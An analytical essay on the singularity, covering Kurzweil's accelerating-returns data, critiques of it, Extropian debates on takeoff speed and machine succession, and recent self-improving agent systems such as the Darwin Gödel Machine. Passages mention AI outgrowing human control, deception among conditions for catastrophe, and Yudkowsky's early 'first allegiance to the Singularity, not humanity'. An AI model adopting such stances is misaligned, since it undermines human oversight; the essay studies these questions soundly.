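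### What the computing record shows

Computing provides the best evidence for the law because it has a natural unit of measurement and a long history. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the 20th century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Because the doubling time fell, growth was faster than exponential.

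The doubling time has not kept falling. Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. On a chart that ends in 2023, that means one doubling every 16 months, slower than the yearly doubling of 2001. The formula he fitted to the 20th-century data implies a gain of about 220,000 times over the same 18 years, roughly twenty times the reported gain. In 2001, he stressed that his data curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, but the new book describes the trend since 1939 as a roughly straight line on such a scale, which means steady exponential growth.

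An 11,200-fold gain in under two decades is still extraordinary, but it does not show why computers improved. Kurzweil's explanation in the 2024 book is that "each advance makes it easier to design the next stage". The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested something close to this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the source of Thorstad's semiconductor figure. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of chip density by the research effort behind it. Density kept doubling about every two years while research effort rose eighteenfold, so productivity halved about every ten years.

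In Kurzweil's second equation, the growth rate is proportional to N. If N stands for research effort, the eighteenfold increase should have cut the doubling time of chips from two years to about six weeks, but the doubling time did not change. Better design software must have helped the engineers, but the problems became harder faster than the tools improved. The chip industry's output fits the first part of Kurzweil's law well, but the growth in research effort needed to sustain it contradicts his explanation.

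Bloom and his co-authors also found falling research productivity in agriculture and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. These findings count against one answer Kurzweil could give, which is that the researchers had measured a single paradigm as it approached its limits and that a new one would make progress easier again.

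### Counting milestones

The claim that all technology accelerates, not only computing, needs evidence from beyond computing. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* offers a chart of major events from the origin of life to the internet, in which the gaps between events shrink towards the present.

Most of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who specialises in forecasting, who did not think they could support Kurzweil's argument. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) describes how he had collected fourteen lists of important events. Only one, by the astronomer Carl Sagan, covered the whole history of the universe with dates. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied another without dates, so Modis added the dates himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth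 "independent" source from a later article by Modis, which was the average of thirteen of the others.

People know more about recent events than distant ones, which may explain much of the pattern. Even if important inventions had always appeared at a constant rate, a list of them would still become more crowded towards the present. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) recalls that an acquaintance told him Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, but he doubted that people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

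Modis himself fitted an S-curve to the milestones and expected change to slow down. He compared its forecasts with those of an exponential curve fitted to the same data, which put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022. The S-curve put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. Modis reports in an update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the exponential's early milestones arrived.

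That counts against the exponential, but Modis also decides what qualifies as a milestone. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now includes AI, together with big data and social media, and dates it to 2023, a decade before his S-curve had predicted any milestone. That is 28 years after the previous milestone, and the two gaps before that were 46 years each, so on his own dates the gaps had not begun to lengthen by the time AI arrived. He nevertheless places AI at the peak of a bell-shaped curve and expects the next milestone around 2050, with a smaller effect. Other entries have moved as well. In 2012 he dated the domestication of fire to 325,000 years before the present, and in 2026 to 700,000.

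*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* draws the opposite conclusion from much the same material. It fits the Modis–Kurzweil series with a function that becomes infinite around 2029. This function is very similar to Heinz von Foerster's 1960 population curve, the one in Thorstad's comparison, which reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, as Alexander (2019) recounts in *1960*. The same list of events can support either an imminent peak or an imminent infinity, so it is weak evidence for both.

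Modis's stronger argument is that every real growth process eventually levels off. Kurzweil agrees, but expects the limits of computation to matter only after this century. The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate from its early part. In 2006, Modis fitted an S-curve to 20th-century population data, with a ceiling of 9 billion people. He reports in the 2012 paper that a later fit to two thousand years of data gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion. In the same paper, he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for some time at about a third of the population, but most of the world's people are now online.

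### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would take a very long time. They argued that faster computers are not enough, because a machine with human abilities also needs the right software, and that writing this software on Kurzweil's schedule would require a massive acceleration in the scientific understanding of the brain.

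They expected science to slow down instead. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they observed that the more deeply researchers study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. More computing power does little to overcome this effect if the slow step is working out what billions of different connections in the brain do.

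Kurzweil had already accepted that hardware alone was insufficient. In a passage from his 2005 book, which AI Impacts reproduces in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he described software as even more critical, and he planned to obtain it by reverse-engineering the brain. In his reply to Allen and Greaves, he argued that they had greatly overstated the complexity of this task because the brain's design has to fit into the human genome, which contains limited information. The brain must therefore build its vast number of connections by repeating simpler patterns and then learning from experience.

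The reply shows that the instructions for growing a brain are compact, but not that they are easy to understand, since a short program can produce behaviour that takes years to analyse.

AI developers have since made progress without settling the dispute. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, AI Impacts' summary of the argument, lists three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. The companies behind today's large language models chose the last of these and trained neural networks on huge collections of text without first explaining human thought. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong to treat understanding the brain as the obstacle to AI. Kurzweil was only partly right about the route. His 2001 essay expected machines to learn by reading the world's literature, but it called reverse-engineering the brain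 "the most compelling scenario". The complexity brake may still apply to medicine and biology, where researchers who want to cure a disease have to understand the body that evolution produced.

### The forecasts for 2029 and 2045

For about two decades, Kurzweil has predicted that AI will reach the human level by 2029 and that the singularity will follow around 2045. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will be able to pass as human by 2029. That date no longer looks eccentric, although the article reports that neuroscientists and AI researchers called it highly unrealistic.

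Kurzweil originally based the later date on the price of computing. In the 2001 essay, he estimated that a human brain can perform 20 million billion calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that capacity around 2023 and the capacity of all human brains combined around 2049. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, he predicted in the 2005 book that $1,000 would buy 10^26 operations a second by the mid-2040s. The machines built each year would then add a billion times the combined capacity of human brains.

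*The Singularity Is Nearer* repeats both dates. In its introduction, Kurzweil writes that the world has "kept on schedule", and defines the singularity as the point at which people merge with AI and expand their intelligence millions of times. He stresses that the term is a metaphor and that no rate of change will become infinite. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, finds the book too idealistic about the social and ethical problems of the singularity.

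The price of computing is behind the schedule in Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. If the computing power that $1,000 buys started at the value his 2001 formula gives for 2005 and doubled every 16 months, as his later figures imply, it would reach 10^26 operations a second in about 2073. The singularity could still arrive earlier, because AI has advanced through better algorithms and much greater spending as well as cheaper hardware. But a forecast of 2045 would then need evidence about how quickly those inputs can grow, which the price trend used to derive the date does not provide.

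## Where transhumanists disagree about speed and the place of humans

Transhumanists were already arguing about the singularity before Kurzweil published his law of accelerating returns. Some expected machines to transform the world within days of passing human-level intelligence, while others expected decades of fast but recognisable growth. The speed matters for people's prospects because a change that takes decades leaves them time to adapt and correct mistakes.

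### The Extropians question Vinge

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one point long enough to test it. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's claims. Thirteen did, including Bostrom, More, Yudkowsky and the science-fiction writer David Brin. Good and Moravec were also invited but sent nothing. Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, the transhumanist group around More. When the magazine *Extropy Online* published the exchange that autumn, Chislenko (1998), one of the thirteen, called the singularity a very interesting idea and "highly controversial".

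More separated two assumptions in Vinge's scenario: that superintelligence follows quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI, and that it then changes everything within hours, days or at most a few weeks. Most people who heard Vinge speak doubted that human-level AI was possible. More was sure that somebody would build it, but he doubted both assumptions. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't used it to make themselves smarter. A machine that thought like a person but much faster would still have to wait for its experiments to finish and for slower colleagues to cooperate.

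Max More also thought that a superintelligence would need money and allies, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which superintelligence makes the whole economy grow a little faster. His example was that businesses used computers for decades before productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work. This is good evidence that customers such as hospitals and factories are slow to adopt new tools, but weaker evidence about an AI that improves other AI inside one company's data centre, where there are few customers to persuade.

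In his own comment, Hanson argued that intelligence explodes to infinity only if becoming 1 per cent smarter stays equally hard, whereas designers usually make the easiest improvements first. His example was Moore's law, which had not accelerated even though computers made engineers "smarter". Bloom and his co-authors later measured this pattern. Chislenko doubted that better hardware alone would help. If engineers can model the intelligence of an insect, he wrote, a million times more memory and speed will give them "a lot of very fast insects". Neural networks have weakened this objection, because larger ones trained on more data can do things that smaller ones cannot.

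Yudkowsky, still in his teens, took the most extreme position. He called the singularity unavoidable and thought its final stage might last a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky (1998) replied to More on the mailing list in *Human AI to superhuman*, and Hanson quoted the core of the argument a day later in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*. The argument concerns a seed AI with a fixed amount of computing power. A more intelligent program can optimise its own code better, which raises its efficiency, meaning the intelligence it gets out of that power. Yudkowsky postulated a "Transcend Point" beyond which these gains would no longer die out. In 2013 he still considered it an open problem whether any real system would reach such a point.

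Vinge conceded some ground in his reply, which Hanson (1998) forwarded to the list under the heading *Singularity*. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that the progress that follows would be harder to understand than past advances. He still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He also suggested watching how programmers built large systems. If they kept using conventional, deterministic methods, he would bet on software failing to keep up with hardware. If the most powerful systems came to rely on unpredictable methods closer to biology, the singularity was probably on its way. Today's leading AI systems fit the second case, because companies train them instead of specifying their behaviour line by line. This supports Vinge on whether machines can become intelligent, but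 not on how abrupt the change would be, since a surge would produce the same sign as a sudden break.

### More's surge and Kurzweil's stream

More took up the same issue with Kurzweil four years later. More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, begin with More's three meanings of the word:

- Wall: change becomes so fast and deep that nobody can say anything useful about what lies beyond it.
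- AI singularity: superintelligent AI follows immediately after human-level AI and leaves people behind. More named this version after Moravec.
- Surge: progress accelerates without approaching infinity, and people become posthuman in stages and at different times.

Max More expected a surge, and Ray Kurzweil agreed that his own formulas implied at least that much. Their dates were also close. Kurzweil estimated 2045, while More thought it would probably happen between 2020 and 2100, with a best guess around mid-century.

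More and Kurzweil disagreed about how much the rest of society could slow technology down. More argued that steel mills, electricity and the telephone took decades to have widespread effects, and that as a business adviser he had seen good software fail because companies did not change their processes and incentives to suit it. Different parts of technology and society advance at different speeds, he wrote, "with the slower holding back the faster". Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the underlying trends. He compared religious and cultural resistance to stones in a stream that the water flows around, and remarked that people who still plough with oxen have not slowed Intel's chip designers.

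The ploughman's slow pace does not hold back Intel, because a slow activity limits a fast one only if the fast one depends on it, as a drug company depends on clinical trials. Kurzweil's own figures support More's argument. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles every year. Over 30 years, those rates multiply computing per dollar about a billionfold and a programmer's output only 32-fold.

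Max More thought that culture would hold technology back until people could understand and adjust their own minds and institutions. Kurzweil's formulas might therefore overstate progress at first and understate it near the end. This makes the predicted surge hard to test, because slow growth today is compatible with a later surge and with no surge at all.

The same difficulty came up in 2025, when More returned to the subject in his online newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with essays such as "Putting Brakes on the Singularity". One reader pointed out that US productivity rose by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. Someone who appears to be More agreed that there is no sign yet of faster economic growth, but added that many enthusiasts expect a sudden break in the trend instead of a smooth exponential. Past productivity figures are therefore evidence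 against Kurzweil's version of the singularity, but are little help in judging Good's.

### One machine or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and debated the same themes live in June 2011. They argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". Much of the dispute was about where the improvement would happen.

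In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team builds an AI that can improve its own design. Other projects can't easily use these improvements because programs with different designs cannot easily exchange parts. The AI might then overtake the rest of the world within weeks or less, before anyone else could copy what it had learned.

Hanson expected AI to develop more like farming or industry did. He rejected the idea that one machine could rapidly transform the economy alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with a chain from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway, in which each invention gives other people a starting point for theirs. In his view, firms buy tools from one another, copy good ideas and hire each other's staff, so no single project gets far ahead. Such an economy could still change very fast, since Hanson had also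 imagined one that doubles every month.

In the 1998 discussion, the computer scientist Anders Sandberg asked how small a group could be and still keep developing technology indefinitely. Knowledge becomes more specialised as it grows, so a project needs experts from ever more fields. He guessed that the minimum lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario requires a single machine to be enough.

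Hanson took his evidence from economic history. He looked for a team that had tried to pull ahead by building tools to improve its own toolmaking. The closest case he knew was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, where researchers in the 1960s used their own software to work better. Engelbart's ideas spread through the whole industry, but his laboratory never pulled ahead of it. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had left the researchers' brains unchanged, so the most important part of the self-improvement loop was missing. He gave more weight to evidence from human evolution.

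Yudkowsky and Hanson also interpret later evidence differently. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level within days by playing only against itself. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a fairly simple design can quickly overtake knowledge that people had accumulated over centuries. Hanson saw another tool that outperforms people at particular tasks, as programs for sorting lists or fitting statistical curves have long done. His reasoning implies that the evidence would favour Yudkowsky only if one project extended its lead across many kinds of work at once. Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much a system gains when it redesigns itself, and a close race between companies provides little evidence about that until such a system exists.

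The evidence so far partly supports both men. Several companies have developed leading AI systems in parallel and adopted each other's methods, as Hanson expected. Econlib, an economics website, agreed with him on this in a comment on the debate, assuming superintelligence arrives at all. But in 1998 Hanson praised CYC, a program that relied on a vast store of common-sense facts entered by hand. A general learning method succeeded instead, which is closer to Yudkowsky's emphasis on design.

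### What people do once machines invent

Transhumanists have given four main answers, and each relies on something different going right.

| Answer | What people do | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Merge with the machines | Join their minds to AI and invent as part of it | Links between brains and computers keep pace with AI |
| Accept the machines as successors | Hand over, and perhaps live on at the margins | The successors are worth having |
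| Steer the first superintelligence | Choose its goals before it outgrows human control | The method works at the first attempt |
| Keep human trial and error in charge | Decide what to adopt and correct what fails | Mistakes stay small enough to correct |

Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI. He told More that he would call the world after the singularity "post biological" rather than "post human", because its intelligence would derive from human designs and could keep human values. Enhanced people could also follow changes that nobody could follow today. But he predicted in the same exchange that nonbiological intelligence would be many trillions of times more powerful than biological intelligence by about mid-century. At that ratio, merging might preserve a person's identity, but the biological part of the merged mind would contribute almost nothing to its inventions.

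Moravec accepted that machines would take over, and regarded them as humanity's "mind children". Vinge described a scenario in which people of the old kind keep the Earth while fierce competition prevails everywhere else. This evolutionary outlook could be harsh towards people. *The Extropian Creed*, a critical portrait of the movement, reproduces an exchange in which somebody refuses to compare failed reptile species with people at the bottom of society, and Moravec answers, "But I would." Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022 and wants AI to develop as fast as possible, has a similar outlook. Its founders declared no particular allegiance to biological life and presented this as a difference from transhumanism. Succession by machines is compatible with any speed of change, because people only have to consent to it. But it does not offer the longer and better lives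 that most transhumanists want for themselves.

Bostrom wanted people to choose a superintelligence's goals. He wrote in the 1998 discussion that it would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that those values would then shape everything it could reach. He concluded that anyone trying to predict the far future should ask what those creators would want. Yudkowsky disagreed at the time. He thought it dangerous to give an AI arbitrary goals, since a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what is good, and he warned, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." He abandoned this position within a few years and made the design of "friendly" AI his life's work. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence built with present methods and that governments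 should stop anyone from trying to build one. He still expects machines to surpass people by a wide margin, but he no longer trusts any laboratory to choose their goals.

Steering one AI system makes most sense if that system gets ahead of the others. In the economy Hanson described, many AI systems with different owners would compete, so designing the first one carefully would not determine what the others did.

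More prefers to keep people experimenting. He opposes "precautionary" rules that block an innovation until somebody proves it safe, because they prevent the errors people learn from. In *The rise of AI*, a reply to one of More's essays, the futurist Wood (2023) accepts this for local failures but not for those that could ruin the whole world. He also challenges More's estimate of the danger, which used a list of eight conditions, such as being uncontrollable, deceptive and self-improving, that an AI would supposedly have to meet before it threatened humanity. If each condition had a 50 per cent chance and all were independent, the combined probability would be about 0.4 per cent. Wood objects that AI could cause a catastrophe in many different ways, whose probabilities add up. His argument is stronger, partly because the conditions are not independent, since a system that deceives people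 is also harder to control.

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and have time to learn from them, so More's answer depends on his forecast of a surge. He has become more cautious about timing. In *A conversation with Max More*, Giulio Prisco, a fellow Extropian, reports that More doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the near future, and expects regulation and culture to slow adoption. Prisco, by contrast, used to find the Extropians' timelines unrealistic, but AI has made him far more optimistic.

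### Whether faster invention is progress

All four answers assume that accelerating technology is worth having if people can find a place in it. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, supports enhancement technologies but denies that history is a record of improvement. He thinks that transhumanists count the problems technology solves and overlook those it creates. One of his examples is "grey goo", an imagined swarm of self-copying nanorobots that devours the environment. Kurzweil proposed a police force of "blue goo" to stop it. If engineers built both, the two inventions would count as advances in a measure of innovation, but people would be about as safe as they were with neither.

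Verdoux also counts the kinds of risk that could end humanity. He finds one or two before 1945 and 23 in a list by Bostrom, most of them from technology. The count is weak evidence, since four of the 23 are catch-all entries for "something unforeseen" and anyone can split one category into two. The grey-goo example is stronger because it does not depend on a count. It shows that machine-driven innovation could accelerate for years without making anyone better off. Verdoux nevertheless considers the transhumanist programme safer than trying to give up advanced technology.

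Transhumanists have several replies. Wood quotes More, who describes their aim as "continual improvement, not perfection or paradise". That answers critics who accuse the movement of promising utopia, but Verdoux doubts that there is improvement at all. In *Hyperagency and Hope*, More accuses many opponents of idolising the "natural" limits of human biology, but Verdoux does not do this. Bostrom has a better response. He suggests replacing "progress" with "technological development", because greater capability does not necessarily make things go better.

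Verdoux draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose 1977 book *Autonomous Technology* examined the common impression that technology develops by its own momentum. Winner described side effects that are "not not intended", meaning that nobody planned them but nothing in the original plan aimed to prevent them. He also described how people gradually adjust their goals to suit their tools. Technology then looks autonomous even though people make every decision. In autonomous innovation, by contrast, machines would choose the next improvement themselves. Kurzweil's image of the stream is open to Winner's criticism because it presents laws and public opposition as obstacles in a natural flow rather than as choices about where to go.

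Vinge observed in 1998 that the most persuasive ideologies often present an outcome as both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim is true, and he saw this combination in Yudkowsky's comments. More told Kurzweil that he feared "Passive Singularitarians", who would wait for technology to save them instead of taking responsibility for the future.

### What the "self" in self-improvement is

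More recent criticism concerns the machines. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is that supposedly improves. There is no single answer, because researchers use "recursive self-improvement" for systems that revise their own output, adapt the software around them, train on data they have generated or carry out AI research. Salvaggio quotes a survey of such methods, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026): "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment."

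In mathematics and much of programming, a computer can check whether an answer is right, so developers can reward a model for correct answers without asking a person. Salvaggio accepts that this training has produced real gains but doubts that it gives models the judgement to direct their own improvement. Many AI agents are copies of one model, so they tend towards the same ideas. He compares a closed loop of them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. He also cites an experiment in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. They handled the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again.

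The comparison with a microphone is too sweeping. A feedback loop degrades into noise when nothing outside it corrects its errors. AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games and kept improving, because the rules of Go determined who had won. AI research is a mixed case. Researchers can run an experiment to measure whether a new training method reduces a model's mistakes, but no automatic test shows whether the experiment was worth running.

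The "self" also doesn't have to be a single program, since most recent writers mean a lineage of systems. The essay *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls this the "easy" form and reserves "hard" for an AI that redesigns itself but keeps its memories and goals. Another essay, *Recursive self improvement is three different things*, adds that people can make an unchanged model more capable by giving it better supporting software, which improves "systems, not … minds". Salvaggio's objection is strongest against a machine that improves itself in isolation, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. It applies less to a company that includes its staff, computers and customers, because such a company receives plenty of correction from outside. But that kind of "self" still includes people and is much closer to Hanson's economy.

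## How AI systems improve AI systems today

Since 2025, several research groups have built programs that rewrite parts of their own code or speed up the software that trains AI models. Almost all of these programs work by trial and error. They have made large gains on problems where a computer can score the result, and far smaller gains where an expert has to judge the quality of the research.

### The working cycle

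A typical system repeats five steps:

1. Propose: a language model reads the current program and the results of earlier attempts, and suggests a change.
2. Implement: the model writes the change into the code.
3. Test: a computer runs the new version and gives it a score.
4. Select: the system keeps or discards the new version according to a set rule.
5. Repeat: the next round starts from a version that the system kept.

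The process needs a starting program, a language model, a test and a computing budget. It produces a program with a higher score and a record of what did not work. People normally choose the goal and write the test before the first round, then leave the system to run.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many projects that use AI to improve AI systems. One of the simplest is Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model on a single graphics chip, runs the training, and checks whether the model's error has fallen. The agent can try many edits this way, but the measure of success stays the same.

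An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model instructions, tools and a memory. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four layers that a system can change: its prompts, its stored memories and skills, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the scaffold's code. The best-known self-modifying systems rewrite the scaffold and leave the model's weights unchanged, because training a large model costs far more than editing a program.

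These systems depend heavily on the test. In Self-Refine, which has no such test, a model criticises and revises its own answers. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang write that the answers stop improving after a few rounds. In other experiments, models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. He wanted a stronger guarantee than a test score, so the machine makes a change only after proving mathematically that the change will help it achieve more of its goal. It searches for these proofs using a formal description of itself and its goal. Each proof must also show that changing now is better than searching further, so the machine would not accept a small gain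 that ruled out a larger one.

No one has built a practical Gödel machine. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with the example of a programming agent that receives an extra tool for running tests. The tool looks useful, but it might confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup. Whether it helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and nobody can derive that from axioms. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version was out of reach until powerful language-model agents appeared, and later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced proof with testing.

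### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one programming agent and builds an archive of variants. In the main experiment, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each round, the DGM picks a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, analyzes a task the parent failed and describes one improvement. The parent then implements it in a copy of its own code.

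The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt 200 in total. The archive keeps every agent that still works, even if it scores lower than its parent. To choose the next parent, the DGM gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an agent with no children that solves only a fifth of its tasks. The rule favours good agents but still selects those with few children. This helped because the best agent's ancestors included two versions that were worse than their parents.

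Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. The researchers also ran versions of the DGM with one part removed.

| Version | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved (sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
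| Full DGM | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Most of the discoveries were ordinary good engineering. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a particular piece of text. They made several attempts at a task and called a model again to choose the best. One learned to check whether it had changed the program or only its tests, and to try again if necessary.

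The third row of the table matters most for recursive self-improvement. When the original agent made all the changes, the score still rose by 19 percentage points, so ordinary search accounts for most of the 30-point gain. The other 11 points came from letting improved agents do the improving. But the full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run that used only the original agent to make changes cost about $10,000. More money might not have helped the cheaper run much, because its progress had slowed early.

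The best agent on SWE-bench roughly matched the leading human-designed open-source agent, which solved 51 per cent of the same 200 tasks. It fell short of the best commercial agents. Some of the gains carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original scaffold. On Polyglot, however, the scaffold evolved with o3-mini, an OpenAI model, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Some of the changes the DGM found may therefore have compensated for the weaknesses of one model.

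### Successors that change the improver

The DGM could not change its instructions for diagnosing failures, its selection rule or its tests, all of which people had written. Later systems have made more of these parts adjustable. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the performance of its descendants. Its name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced the term "clade" for an ancestor and its descendants. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves the evaluators along with the agents.

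*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness. The DGM gets better at modifying itself because it practises programming, and self-modification is a programming task. An agent that practised poetry would not get better at rewriting its own code. A hyperagent therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in one program, and it can edit both.

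On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM, although nobody had designed them for programming. They also improved at reviewing papers and at designing rewards for training robots, tasks on which the DGM did poorly without special adaptation. They added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked to themselves. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved evolved hyperagents to a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, the hyperagents still produced better graders. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the hyperagents that makes improvements.

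This is better evidence of learning to improve than a higher score on a single benchmark would be. But the language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed the same. The paper does not claim that the improvement is unlimited or that it accelerates by itself.

### Improving the code that trains AI

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves other programs instead of its own code. An engineer supplies a program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Google's Gemini models propose edits. AlphaEvolve stores the resulting programs with their scores and shows some of them to the models in later rounds.

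Google used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini. It made an important routine for multiplying matrices 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The routine therefore probably took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. These savings are valuable at Google's scale but small for a feedback loop, since it would take about 70 successive savings of 1 per cent to halve the training time.

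Google reported how many programs AlphaEvolve generates in a search, but not what the search costs in dollars. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of programs, while an earlier system, FunSearch, needed millions. Testing a single program can take hours on specialised chips.

Anthropic tests its models on a similar problem. It gives a model the code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, its best model made the code run about three times as fast as the original. In April 2026, its best model made it run about 52 times as fast as the original.

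This kind of task suits machines. The whole problem is in the code, so the model does not have to find out what somebody wants. Each attempt quickly produces a clear number, and a failed attempt does little harm. A program can also check that the faster code still trains the model properly. The model also does not have to decide which problem is worth solving. The result depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its own large models 52 times faster.

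Agents have done well on other tasks that are scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat expert human results at speeding up the training of small language models and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. This claim is hard to assess because OpenAI's 81-page document about GPT-5.6 does not mention it.

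### Research without an automatic score

In the experiment that Salvaggio cited against closed loops, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do open-ended research, which includes choosing hypotheses and recognising dead ends. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, one of the original paper's authors graded the agent's result like a conference submission. The agents could not look up the answers because the human results were not yet public.

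One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's stable patterns of behaviour, or "personas", into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions less accurate.

Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for graphics chips, its own computer and full web access. The team extended the original five-day deadline by a day, repaired a software fault and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly, but gave them no scientific advice.

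| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Early exploration | Planned 42 hours, settled on a method after 5 | Rejected six approaches within 14 hours |
| Share of the model budget spent | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References, compared with the human paper | 16 against 52 | 36 against 69 |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the twelve collaborators who made predictions beforehand underestimated the agents' engineering, expecting them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the human authors' early ideas.

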